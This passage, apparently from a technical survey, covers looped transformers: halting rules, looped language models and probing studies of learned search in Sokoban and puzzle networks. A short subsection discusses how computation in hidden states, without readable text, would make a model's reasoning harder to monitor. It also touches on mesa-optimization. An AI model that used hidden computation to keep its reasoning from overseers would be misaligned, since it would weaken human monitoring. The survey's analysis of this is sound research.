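To train the stop, Kuo and colleagues draw a single stopping depth for each example and adjust the gate according to the loss at that depth, whereas PonderNet averages the loss over all depths. They suggest that varying the depth during training makes a looped transformer less dependent on an exact number of iterations. A learned stop can therefore improve the block itself, even when the aim isn't to save computation.

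### Stopping without a gate

A network can also stop when its state stops changing. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea interpret deep equilibrium networks, a related design, as having such a rule built in. The rule suits a network that settles into a fixed point, but Labovich's sudoku results show that a network can settle on a wrong answer.

A convergence rule works poorly for serial search. The search's state must change as it tries each candidate, but its output may remain "nothing found" throughout. A rule that compares successive outputs would stop the search after two iterations. A rule that compares full states would do better, but a small change to a counter may fall below its threshold.

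In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) use two rules to choose the number of iterations at test time. One of them, the oracle rule, uses known step counts, as in training, so it sets the number of iterations by input length.

The other rule selects the iteration at which the network is most confident. It runs the network up to a maximum number of iterations and records the answer at each one, with the probability the network gives that answer. If the probabilities at iterations 4, 5 and 6 are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90, it takes the answer from iteration 5. Fan and colleagues can apply the rule to each input separately or choose one iteration for a whole batch of inputs of the same length. The rule saves no computation, because it compares all the iterations before choosing, and it cannot choose an iteration beyond the maximum.

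High confidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the network assigns the probability to its own answer without checking that answer against the conditions of the problem. Confident answers are usually correct on inputs like those in training, but this may not hold on the much harder inputs that need a long search.

### Separating the stop from the computation

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, July 2026) investigates why learned gates often perform poorly. In PonderNet's training method, the gate chooses when to stop, and its probabilities also weight the loss at each iteration. The gate therefore affects what the block learns to do at each iteration.

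To separate the two roles, Popescu and colleagues trained some looped transformers without a gate and gave the loss at each iteration a fixed weight. One version used equal weights, and another used geometric weights of 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17% for six iterations, with the remainder going to the last. After training, they added a simple stopping rule. Confidence rules stop the loop when, for instance, the top answer outscores the runner-up by a set margin. Convergence rules stop it when the output or the state barely changes.

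The main task was arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The expressions had up to ten operations, and the networks looped a block of four layers at most six times. For each level of accuracy, the table gives the smallest average number of iterations that reached it, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
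|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Linear gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

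The comparison favoured the gates, because Popescu and colleagues picked the best β for each gate but used the same margin rule for all the networks without gates.

The gates did learn to stop later on longer, harder expressions. But stopping later helps only if the later answers are good. Popescu and colleagues also checked the answer at every iteration, ignoring the gate, and found that joint training often made those answers less accurate. One network with a gate reached only 76% accuracy even after all six iterations, while a network with fixed weights reached 100%.

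In a further experiment to locate the fault, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them, so that the gates could no longer affect the computation. The new gates worked well on networks that had been trained with fixed weights, but were no better than the original gates on networks that had been trained together with a gate. This showed that the gates could learn a good stopping rule, but joint training had produced a poor sequence of states to choose from.

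This may happen because training can reduce the average loss either by improving the answer at an iteration or by moving weight away from that iteration. If the gate gives the second iteration a weight of 2% on hard expressions, errors there have little effect on how the block is trained, so the answers stay poor and raising the weight would not reduce the loss. Fixed geometric weights give that iteration 21% however hard the expression is.

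Popescu and colleagues do not take their results as "evidence against learned halting in principle", and their experiments support that caution. A very large β would force the gate's probabilities to match the prior, making joint training the same as training with fixed weights. They tried values only up to 0.1 for the geometric prior, so a stronger penalty might close much of the gap. Training the block first and the gate afterwards already works in their tests.

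On a parity task with strings of up to 40 bits, all the methods were about 99% accurate. The confidence rules stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 iterations on average, and the gates after 1.4 to 2.4. On both tasks, the block solved most problems in a single pass, so the experiments show little about stopping a long computation.

The study also covered Ouro, a family of looped language models with a trained gate and at most four iterations. Popescu and colleagues left the models unchanged and compared the gate with simple rules on six benchmarks at two model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of these 12 comparisons and used fewer iterations in seven, but did both in only three. Most differences in accuracy were below one percentage point and came from single runs. Picking the best of several simple rules for each benchmark also slightly favored the rules over the single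 gate. On this evidence, Ouro's gate is about as good as a simple confidence or convergence rule.

### Step costs and caps on long runs

A penalty per step limits how long a search can be worth running. A network that gives both answers to a yes-or-no question a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A perfect answer can reduce the loss by only that much, so with a penalty of τ per step, a search of more than 0.69/τ steps adds more in penalties than it can save in loss. The limit is about 69 steps for τ = 0.01 and 6,900 for τ = 0.0001, the smallest penalty that Graves tried. An exhaustive search over 20 yes-no variables can take 1,048,576 steps, which would require τ to be below 0.0000007.

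Graves's parity results show this trade-off. With a high penalty, the number of steps stayed roughly the same as the problems got harder, and the errors rose sharply. This fits what Hubinger and colleagues expect, that a penalty on running time favours heuristics over search, although parity needs no search. Graves also suspects that higher penalties lead a network to process larger chunks of the input at each step, so a penalty may compress a procedure instead of eliminating it.

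Soft stopping probabilities also cause problems in long runs, even without a penalty for extra steps. Suppose a network checks candidates perfectly, but its halting unit gives a stopping probability of 0.000045 whenever a candidate fails. Under adaptive computation time, the running sum would reach 0.99 after about 22,000 failures and end the search with no solution. If the right candidate came up at step 10,000, the failed candidates would make up 45% of the output. PonderNet would not blend the candidates, but it would have a 36% chance of having stopped on a wrong one by then. Much smaller stopping probabilities would postpone these problems, and an exact yes-or-no test, like the one that ends a program on Loom, would avoid them.

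A cap on the number of steps ends the run whether or not the search has succeeded, and in all these methods the network returns an answer as usual. Adaptive computation time gives the last step all the remaining weight, and PonderNet returns the answer from the last step. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the search finished.

Developers can raise the cap after training, but a search that runs past the original cap would also depend on depth extrapolation. The caps in Graves's experiments mattered mainly early in training, because the networks ended up using far fewer than 100 steps.

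A cap on the number of steps prevents long internal searches more dependably than a penalty on each step. Graves's networks learned to run for many steps while being penalized for only a few, but no network, whatever its weights, can run past a limit that outside code enforces.

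## Looped language models trained on text

Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, which doesn't specify how many iterations a looped model needs for each prediction. Developers choose the number and usually keep it small. The models below typically use between 2 and 32 iterations. The largest training run covered 18 trillion tokens.

Researchers judge what looping adds by comparing a looped model with an untied model, which has separate weights in every layer. If the two have the same number of parameters, the comparison favours looping, because running a block four times takes four times the computation of running it once. If they use the same amount of computation per token, the untied model has more parameters.

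### Reasoning gains and memory for facts

Saunshi and colleagues made both comparisons with models trained on 250 billion tokens. Their equal-compute baseline had 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters. One looped model ran four layers six times, for the same total of 24. The equal-parameter baseline ran four layers once.

| Test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run six times | 24 separate layers |
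|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% |
| Maths word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% |
| Reasoning primitives | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Looping closed about half of the gap between the two baselines on perplexity and on questions answered from memory, and 77% of it on maths word problems. The looped model beat the much larger model on the reasoning primitives, which are short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?" in which the model has to follow at most one reference back. The puzzle results suggest that looping helps a model use the information in its input, but the puzzles don't require a long computation.

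A 12-layer block that ran twice scored 34.3% on the word problems, five points above the 24-layer baseline. A variant that looped only its middle layers, with the same parameters and computation, scored 28.3%, so the advantage may depend on the exact design or be partly due to chance.

Exact weight tying may not be necessary. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with separate weights and a penalty that pulled each group of four layers towards the next group. The groups ended up almost identical. The model's perplexity was 7.38, about the same as the baseline's, but it scored 36.4% on word problems, compared with the baseline's 29.3%. An ordinary transformer could therefore come close to running a loop.

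Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, found a similar difference between storing facts and using them. In their controlled experiments, models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but looped models were much better at combining facts.

### Equal parameters and equal compute

Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, using a random number of iterations that averaged 32. They also trained a comparison model that ran the same layers once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the comparison model solved 1.8%. The looped model led by seven points on simple science questions but by only two on the harder ones in the ARC challenge set, which does not fit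 well with Geiping and colleagues' description of the advantage as larger on harder tasks.

The twin has as many parameters as the looped model but does less computation. With 32 iterations, the looped model does as much computation per token as an untied model with about 50 billion parameters. But the finished looped model performed only about as well as OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on three times as much text, and much worse than OLMo 2, a later model of the same size as OLMo-7B. Geiping and colleagues point out that their data mixture was largely untested and that they skipped the usual lowering of the learning rate at the end of training.

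Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens and compared them with other developers' models. The smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and runs four iterations, scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Qwen3-4B, an untied model with four billion parameters, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, the same Ouro model scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%.

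Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as efficient. But four passes through 1.4 billion parameters require at least as much computation as one pass through four billion. The training data also differed, and Ouro's included many worked solutions. The results show that a small looped model can be very good, but they don't show how much of its quality comes from the loop.

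In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a coding model, with one, two, three and four iterations. Each version had seven billion parameters and was trained on the same 18 trillion tokens. The version with two iterations averaged 46.5% over ten benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for one iteration. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs, the score rose from 43.0% to 64.4%. These are large gains for one extra iteration, but the comparison includes no untied model with more parameters.

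*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped design that also beats untied models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. At 1.3 billion parameters and eight iterations, it scored 28.4 on the Core benchmark collection, against 25.5 for the untied model. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, nearly matching the larger untied model. However, Parcae loops the middle third of its layers eight times, so it applies 3.3 times as many layers per token as an untied model of the same size. The smaller Parcae model therefore uses less memory than the larger untied model, but no less computation.

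Prairie and colleagues also fixed both the number of parameters and the total training compute, so a model with fewer iterations could train on more text. With the smallest budget, models with 140 million parameters had Core scores of 7.9 with one iteration and 7.6 with two. With 64 times that budget, they scored 15.0 with one iteration and 16.2 with ten. Looping thus became worthwhile once the small model had already seen a lot of text.

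*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The models need equal compute but store different numbers of parameters. Models that ran their layers twice beat unlooped models at each of four sizes. This is better evidence for looping than an equal-parameter comparison, but it covers only two iterations.

Each additional iteration helps less than the one before. LoopCoder-v2's developers cite an estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues that running a block r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. By this estimate, four iterations are worth about 1.9 blocks and 32 iterations about 4.9. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also models the gain from looping as having a limit, which depends on how many subnetworks each token uses.

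### Where added iterations stop helping

Small networks trained on prefix sums with 30 iterations went on to run for 500 and solve much longer problems. Language models have not extrapolated in this way. Prairie and colleagues trained models with an average of μ iterations, where μ ranged from 2 to 12, and ran them for up to 24. The loss after T iterations closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT/μ),

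where L∞, Z and z are fitted constants. The loss levelled off near T = μ. Since T appears only in the ratio T/μ, a model trained with twice as many iterations also needs about twice as many at test time to get equally close to its limit. These losses are averages over all tokens, so they could hide a few difficult tokens that would benefit from a longer run.

The limit can also depend on the task and the input. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, the model of Geiping and colleagues was near its best after 8 iterations. On the ARC challenge questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained no worked examples. With one example, it improved until about 20 iterations, and with 25 to 50 examples, it improved until 32. More iterations apparently helped the model use a longer prompt.

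A prediction that settles slowly doesn't necessarily mean that the problem requires more reasoning. Geiping and colleagues stopped each token's loop once its prediction had almost stopped changing. The model took about 3.5 more iterations on moral-scenario questions than on high-school mathematics questions, which seem more likely to need a long calculation.

LoopCoder-v2 performs worse when trained with more than two iterations. The versions with three and four iterations averaged 36.9% and 34.3%, both below the version with one. The likely reason is an unusual design that saves time. From the second iteration on, each token receives its left-hand neighbour's state from the previous iteration instead of its own, so the model can run the second iteration for one token alongside the first iteration for the next. Generating a token therefore takes little longer than a single pass, but the model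 gains almost no serial steps between reading a token and predicting the next.

Yang and colleagues argue that each extra iteration brings a smaller gain while the harm from the shift between neighbours stays the same. Their measurements support this only in part. In the four-iteration model, predictions changed by 1.75 at the second iteration, 1.32 at the third and 1.58 at the fourth. They call this modest dip a collapse and attribute the rise at the end to the model preparing its output. They also report that the harm exceeds the gain by a factor of 30 to 45, but they measure the harm as a distance between states and the gain as a difference between probability distributions, so the ratio has no clear meaning. Training the same model without the shift would be a better test.

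*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, a method that turns existing language models, the largest with three billion parameters, into looped ones. LOTUS places 150 blank positions between a question and its answer, then runs the whole model over these positions six times. Training on 385,000 maths problems teaches the model to predict one token of a correct written solution from the final state at each position.

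LOTUS solved 70.0% of the GSM8K test problems. The same base model solved 71.5% when trained to write out its reasoning and 38.3% when trained to answer immediately. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds for the reasoning, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the training solutions used full sentences instead of short formulas, LOTUS was still about as accurate as written reasoning, and its reasoning stage was 6.9 times as fast.

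The number of iterations in LOTUS matters during training as well as in use. The model trained with six iterations solved 40.0% of the problems when Fan and colleagues stopped it after two. A model trained with only two iterations solved 14.6%, fewer than the model that answered at once. Running the six-iteration model for a seventh iteration lowered its score from 70.0% to 69.3%.

| Model | Iterations in training | Where gains stop | What happens beyond |
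|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues, four-layer block | Fixed, from 1 to 12 | Still improving at 12, but more slowly | No model trained with more |
| Geiping and colleagues | Random, average 32 | From about 8 to at least 32, depending on task and prompt | Scores level off |
| Zhu and colleagues, Ouro | 8 at first, then 4 | Developers chose 4 for stability | Training with 8 caused loss spikes |
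| Prairie and colleagues, Parcae | Random, average 2 to 12 | Near the training average | Loss levels off |
| Yang and colleagues, LoopCoder-v2 | Fixed, from 1 to 4 | 2 | Models trained with 3 or 4 do worse |
| Fan and colleagues, LOTUS | Fixed at 6 | 6 | Score falls slightly at 7 |

The rows for Saunshi and colleagues and for LoopCoder-v2 compare separately trained models, so they do not show what happens when one model runs for longer. The block sizes also range from four layers to an entire language model.

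### These counts beside the budgets in theory

Geiping and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. For an input of this length, log₂ n is 12, (log₂ n)² is 144, n² is about 17 million and 2^n has 1,234 digits. Four iterations are a third of log₂ n, and 32 are between log₂ n and (log₂ n)². None of these models systematically increases its iteration count as the input gets longer, so in the theorems' terms the count is constant and the computation behind each predicted token stays within TC^0.

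These models are still fairly deep relative to realistic input lengths, however. Ouro's blocks have 24 or 48 layers, so four iterations apply 96 or 192 layers, and the model of Geiping and colleagues applies 132. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction for regular languages would need 105 layers for 4,096 symbols. Some algorithms that take log n rounds could therefore fit within the depth of these models, if the models learned them in training.

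With exhaustive search, a model could cover only 17 yes-no variables, even if it tested a different candidate at each of 4,096 positions in each of 32 iterations.

The number of iterations is also likely to grow slowly. In Parcae's experiments with a fixed number of parameters, the best number of iterations grew as training compute to the power 0.40. At that rate, doubling the iterations takes about 5.7 times the compute, and going from ten to 1,000 would take 100,000 times as much. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and developers with that much compute would probably enlarge the model too.

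A model can take more serial steps by writing tokens, because it runs the loop again for each one. Normally, a long chain of steps has to pass through the written text. Geiping and colleagues tried starting the loop for each new token from the final state of the previous token instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two iterations per token. In principle, it also lets an unwritten computation continue for as long as the model keeps generating. However, their design encourages the loop to settle into the same state from any starting point, which would erase much of the previous state's contents.

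### Instability and the cost of training

More iterations make training less stable because each pass can amplify an error from the one before. Prairie and colleagues analyse this by writing an iteration as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where h is the state, e is the embedded input and R contains the nonlinear operations. Without R, the state grows without limit if A has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size. A factor of 1.1, for example, becomes 21 after 32 iterations. In the training runs that failed, the largest eigenvalue had reached 1 or more.

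Parcae prevents this by making A diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the earlier design did so at only the lowest, or at the lowest two with extra rescaling of the state. Parcae also rescales the injected input, and during training it samples the number of iterations separately for each sequence rather than once per batch. The analysis omits R, so it does not guarantee that the full loop is stable.

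The repair may have a drawback for long computations, because a factor of 0.9 leaves only 3% of a stored value after 32 iterations. The nonlinear part therefore has to keep rewriting any value that later iterations need.

Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before their successful one. In the first, the tokens' states became more alike with each iteration until they were identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore its previous state, so 32 iterations gave the same perplexity as one. A different arrangement of the rescaling steps and a lower learning rate solved both problems. Ouro's developers began with eight iterations but switched to four after the loss spiked. They also used larger batches and lower learning rates than they would for an ordinary model of the same size.

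Training also needs a lot of memory, because computing gradients through every iteration means storing or recomputing the intermediate results of each. Geiping and colleagues therefore trace gradients through only the last eight iterations, however many the model ran, and Prairie and colleagues trace them through half the average number. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), Schwethelm and colleagues found that this truncation weakens the benefit of looping but still lowers the loss for a given number of forward iterations, because the saved compute can be used for more training.

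Truncation could make a long internal search harder to learn. If a choice at iteration 10 determines whether the model succeeds at iteration 32, backpropagating through only the last eight iterations sends no gradient through the state to that choice. The block would have to learn good early choices indirectly, from runs that end sooner.

Another way to save compute is to start from an ordinary pretrained model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts one into a looped model and continues training it on text, with average iteration counts of 4, 8 or 32. The number of iterations increases during training. This avoids running a deep loop throughout pretraining, but it does not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model.

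At inference, an ordinary loop multiplies the time per token by the number of iterations. It also multiplies the size of the cache of attention keys and values unless iterations share it. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse a cache with room for four iterations without losing quality on a conversation benchmark. LoopCoder-v2 keeps the full cache only for the first iteration, and later iterations add a window of 64 recent tokens.

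### Research releases and commercial use

Large companies are studying looped language models. Saunshi and colleagues worked mostly at Google, Ouro's developers included researchers at ByteDance, and the first author of the LOTUS paper works at Microsoft. Ouro, LoopCoder-v2 and the model of Geiping and colleagues are available to download and test. However, these papers and releases do not establish whether any leading laboratory uses a looped model in its commercial products.

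Ouro's variable number of iterations also complicated reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to improve a model's reasoning after pretraining. This training requires generating many answers quickly, and the standard software for doing so expects the same computation for every token, while Ouro can stop after different numbers of iterations. Zhu and colleagues tried working around this and also tried fixing the number of iterations at four, but neither attempt improved on the model they already had. They suggest that the small models may have had little room left to improve.

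### Computation without readable text

A chain of thought gives people something to read, even if it does not fully describe how the model reached its answer. Geiping and colleagues present reasoning without such text mainly as an advantage. They hope that hidden states can capture reasoning that is hard to put into words, and that a model could explore several directions at once instead of following one line of text. If this worked, the model's reasoning would also be harder to monitor.

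Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's successive hidden states agree better with its final answers than a written chain of thought does. They take this as a sign that the states help produce the answer instead of justifying it afterwards. But even when an intermediate state agrees with the answer, a reader may not be able to tell from it how the model reached that answer.

LOTUS shows that developers can train hidden states to be partly readable. When Fan and colleagues converted the states into tokens, the top token matched the reference solution 71% of the time. The states also gave some probability to numbers from other valid solutions, which the top tokens alone don't show. The model computes its answer directly from the hidden states, and the decoded text captures only part of what they contain.

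This readability depends on training the intermediate steps with written solutions. Without any training on those steps, the same looped model still solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 38.3% when it answered immediately. A model can therefore gain much of the benefit of hidden computation without being trained to keep it readable. In this case, developers had a reason to prefer the readable version because it was also more accurate.

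Looping has not replaced written reasoning in the larger models. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Ouro that write out their reasoning. A version of LoopCoder-v2 scored 62.3% with written reasoning on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 35.4% without written reasoning. People can still read what these models write, but the computation that the loop adds between tokens may not appear in the text.

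## Evidence of search inside trained looped networks

To tell whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its hidden state, because a network can be accurate or run for many iterations without searching. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as a future move, from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the state and check whether the output changes to match.

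### What would count as evidence

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search. Their definition of search is close to the earlier one of internal search, with complete or partial plans as the candidates. A network can have a plan without searching, for example if it has memorised what to do in similar positions.

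To show that a network searches, researchers would need to find three things:

1. **Candidates.** The state contains at least two competing candidates before the network acts on one.
2. **Scores.** Each candidate has a value in the state that predicts which one will win.
3. **Effects.** Raising a losing candidate's score makes the network choose it, and deleting the winner makes it choose the runner-up.

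### Dead ends and spreading labels

Some procedures solve mazes without comparing routes. In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and the lines are open passages:

```
S --- A --- B --- G
      |     |
      C     D --- E
```

Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks every cell that has only one open neighbour, except S and G. The first round blocks C and E. That leaves D with one open neighbour, so the second round blocks D. The remaining cells, S, A, B and G, form the route.

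Label spreading starts by marking S, and in each round it marks the neighbours of all marked cells. It reaches A first, then B and C, then D and G. If each cell stores the round in which it was marked, following the numbers down from G to S gives the shortest route. Textbooks call this breadth-first search, but it is not search in the sense used here because it does not score alternative routes.

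Repeated doubling, the method described earlier for graph connectivity, does not compare routes either. It marks two points as connected only if they are, so there are no failed candidates to discard. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can carry out this method even if its weights store some of the edges.

A search that tried routes one at a time might follow S–A–C, then S–A–B–D–E, then S–A–B–G. Opening a passage between C and D would distinguish search from dead-end filling, because the maze would then have two routes to G, one with three moves and one with five. Dead-end filling would block only E and return both routes merged, while a search for the shortest route would return S–A–B–G.

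Label spreading also passes this test. Adding dead-end branches may slow a search that tries routes one at a time, but it does not delay label spreading's arrival at G. A search that tries many routes in parallel may be just as fast as label spreading, so the clearest test is to change a score, because label spreading has no value that represents a whole route.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the maze network of Bansal and colleagues on mazes with loops. On 143,000 mazes, 98.8% of the network's answers matched those of dead-end filling, including wrong answers that left loops in place. This is strong evidence that the network does not compare routes.

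The training mazes always started at a dead end. When the start had several openings, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes. The network therefore seems to approximate dead-end filling in a way that depends on features of its training mazes. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze solver that appears to work inwards from dead ends.

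Knutson and colleagues also trained networks on mazes with loops. Even a few loops in the mazes greatly improved accuracy, but the networks became worse at larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify what algorithm the networks used.

Simpler tests are less informative. Bansal and colleagues set a network's state to zero after it had solved a maze, and it solved the maze again from the injected input. The network could have recovered by dead-end filling or by restarting a search, so this test doesn't distinguish between them. A state that keeps changing is also poor evidence of search. Knutson and colleagues found that on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, the network's state ended up alternating between two values indefinitely, although its answers were correct.

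### Plans in Sokoban networks

The best evidence of learned search comes from studies of networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The studies use Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRCs are convolutional networks without attention, not transformers.

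The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer keeps a set of values for every square of the board and carries them over to the next move. The network is trained by reinforcement learning from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites a result of 99.3% on standard test levels after two billion training steps.

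In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the 32 values that one layer stores for a single square, to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Over the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

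To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

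| Layer | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses its plans. Bush and colleagues set only the first step of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. But they suppressed the short route directly instead of changing a score, so the experiment does not show that the network compares values. Their evidence that it evaluates plans is a set of examples in which it starts planning a shorter route, abandons it and switches to a longer one that works.

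Extra computation improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 more passes, the network's plans predicted its later actions more accurately. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, mostly by preventing the network from pushing the first box too early. Waiting for more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit.

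The network also learned to gain computing time by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, although every move reduced its reward. Its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. A limit on passes per move therefore did not limit how long the network could compute before an irreversible push.

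Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a value for each plan. The number of waiting steps a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

### A score in the same network?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and partly reversed this conclusion. They found that particular values at each square represent movement in a particular direction. The network builds its plans as follows:

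1. It activates short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
2. On each pass, it extends these segments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

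In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network has competing candidates and a mechanism that chooses between them. They also found the main components of the algorithm in four other trained networks.

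They regard a path's activation strength as similar to a learned value, and claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. This is the weaker part of their case, because the activations do not reflect a path's length even though training deducts 0.1 points for each move. The network usually chooses the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

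The procedure resembles the simpler maze methods, since erasing a blocked path from its end is like dead-end filling and favouring the path that connects first is like label spreading. But this network can represent two workable routes and choose between them, which the maze network of Bansal and colleagues could not do. This network's procedure counts as search if a preference built into the speed and strength of activations counts as a score, but the evidence is incomplete if a score has to estimate how good an outcome would be.

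The result may not carry over to looped transformers. A convolutional network has a fixed place in its state for each square and passes information between neighbouring squares, which suits Sokoban and makes the plans easy to read. The network also carries its state from move to move, and *Looped Actor* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces the depth needed within each move. Looping may not be necessary for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without recurrence.

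### Small puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is closer to a looped transformer. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published it in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, which update a shared state. An outer loop runs the modules repeatedly, and a learned rule determines when to stop.

HRM's developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer how to transform coloured grids from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. When ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size inside the same outer loop, the score fell by only about five percentage points.

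The outer loop mattered much more. Raising the maximum from one pass to two added 13 points, and raising it to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using more passes during training rather than after it. A model trained with up to 16 passes and then run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

A long search at run time therefore cannot explain most of HRM's score, although even one outer pass includes several steps of the inner modules. ARC Prize found that HRM mainly learns the specific puzzles it is tested on. It trains on the worked examples from those puzzles, and it receives an identifier for each puzzle instead of seeing the examples again. When ARC Prize trained it on these puzzles alone, it still scored 31%. Much of the search for a rule thus happens during training, through gradient descent.

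The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, replaces the two modules with one network of about seven million parameters. ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), 10.75 points came from voting over many predictions, and giving the model the wrong puzzle identifier reduced its accuracy to zero. These results show that TRM's score depends heavily on parts of the system other than the loop, though they do not show how much the loop contributes.

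Sudoku experiments show more clearly what happens during the loop. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied an HRM that solved 55% of a set of very hard puzzles. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly with each pass, but on a single puzzle the error often stayed level for many passes and then suddenly dropped to zero. In other cases, the state settled permanently on a wrong grid.

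Ren and Liu interpret these wrong states as local optima of a measure that counts conflicts between digits. This would resemble a local search, which improves one candidate in small steps until no small change makes it better. But Ren and Liu chose the measure themselves, and the network may not use it. To show that the network searches, researchers would have to find something like a conflict count in its state and show that changing that count changes the answer.

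The network's failures suggest that it has no reliable way to check whether an answer is correct. On puzzles with one row or one cell missing, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. It never solved some puzzles with a single blank cell, which any ordinary search would fill almost immediately. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this problem and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

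Ren and Liu then reached 96.9% by also varying the input puzzles and using several versions of the trained model, so most of the improvement came from producing more guesses outside the network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a study by Miyanishi and Morimura that intervenes on the internal states of both HRM and TRM. This kind of experiment is needed to find out whether either model compares candidates within a run.

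### Hidden states in looped language models

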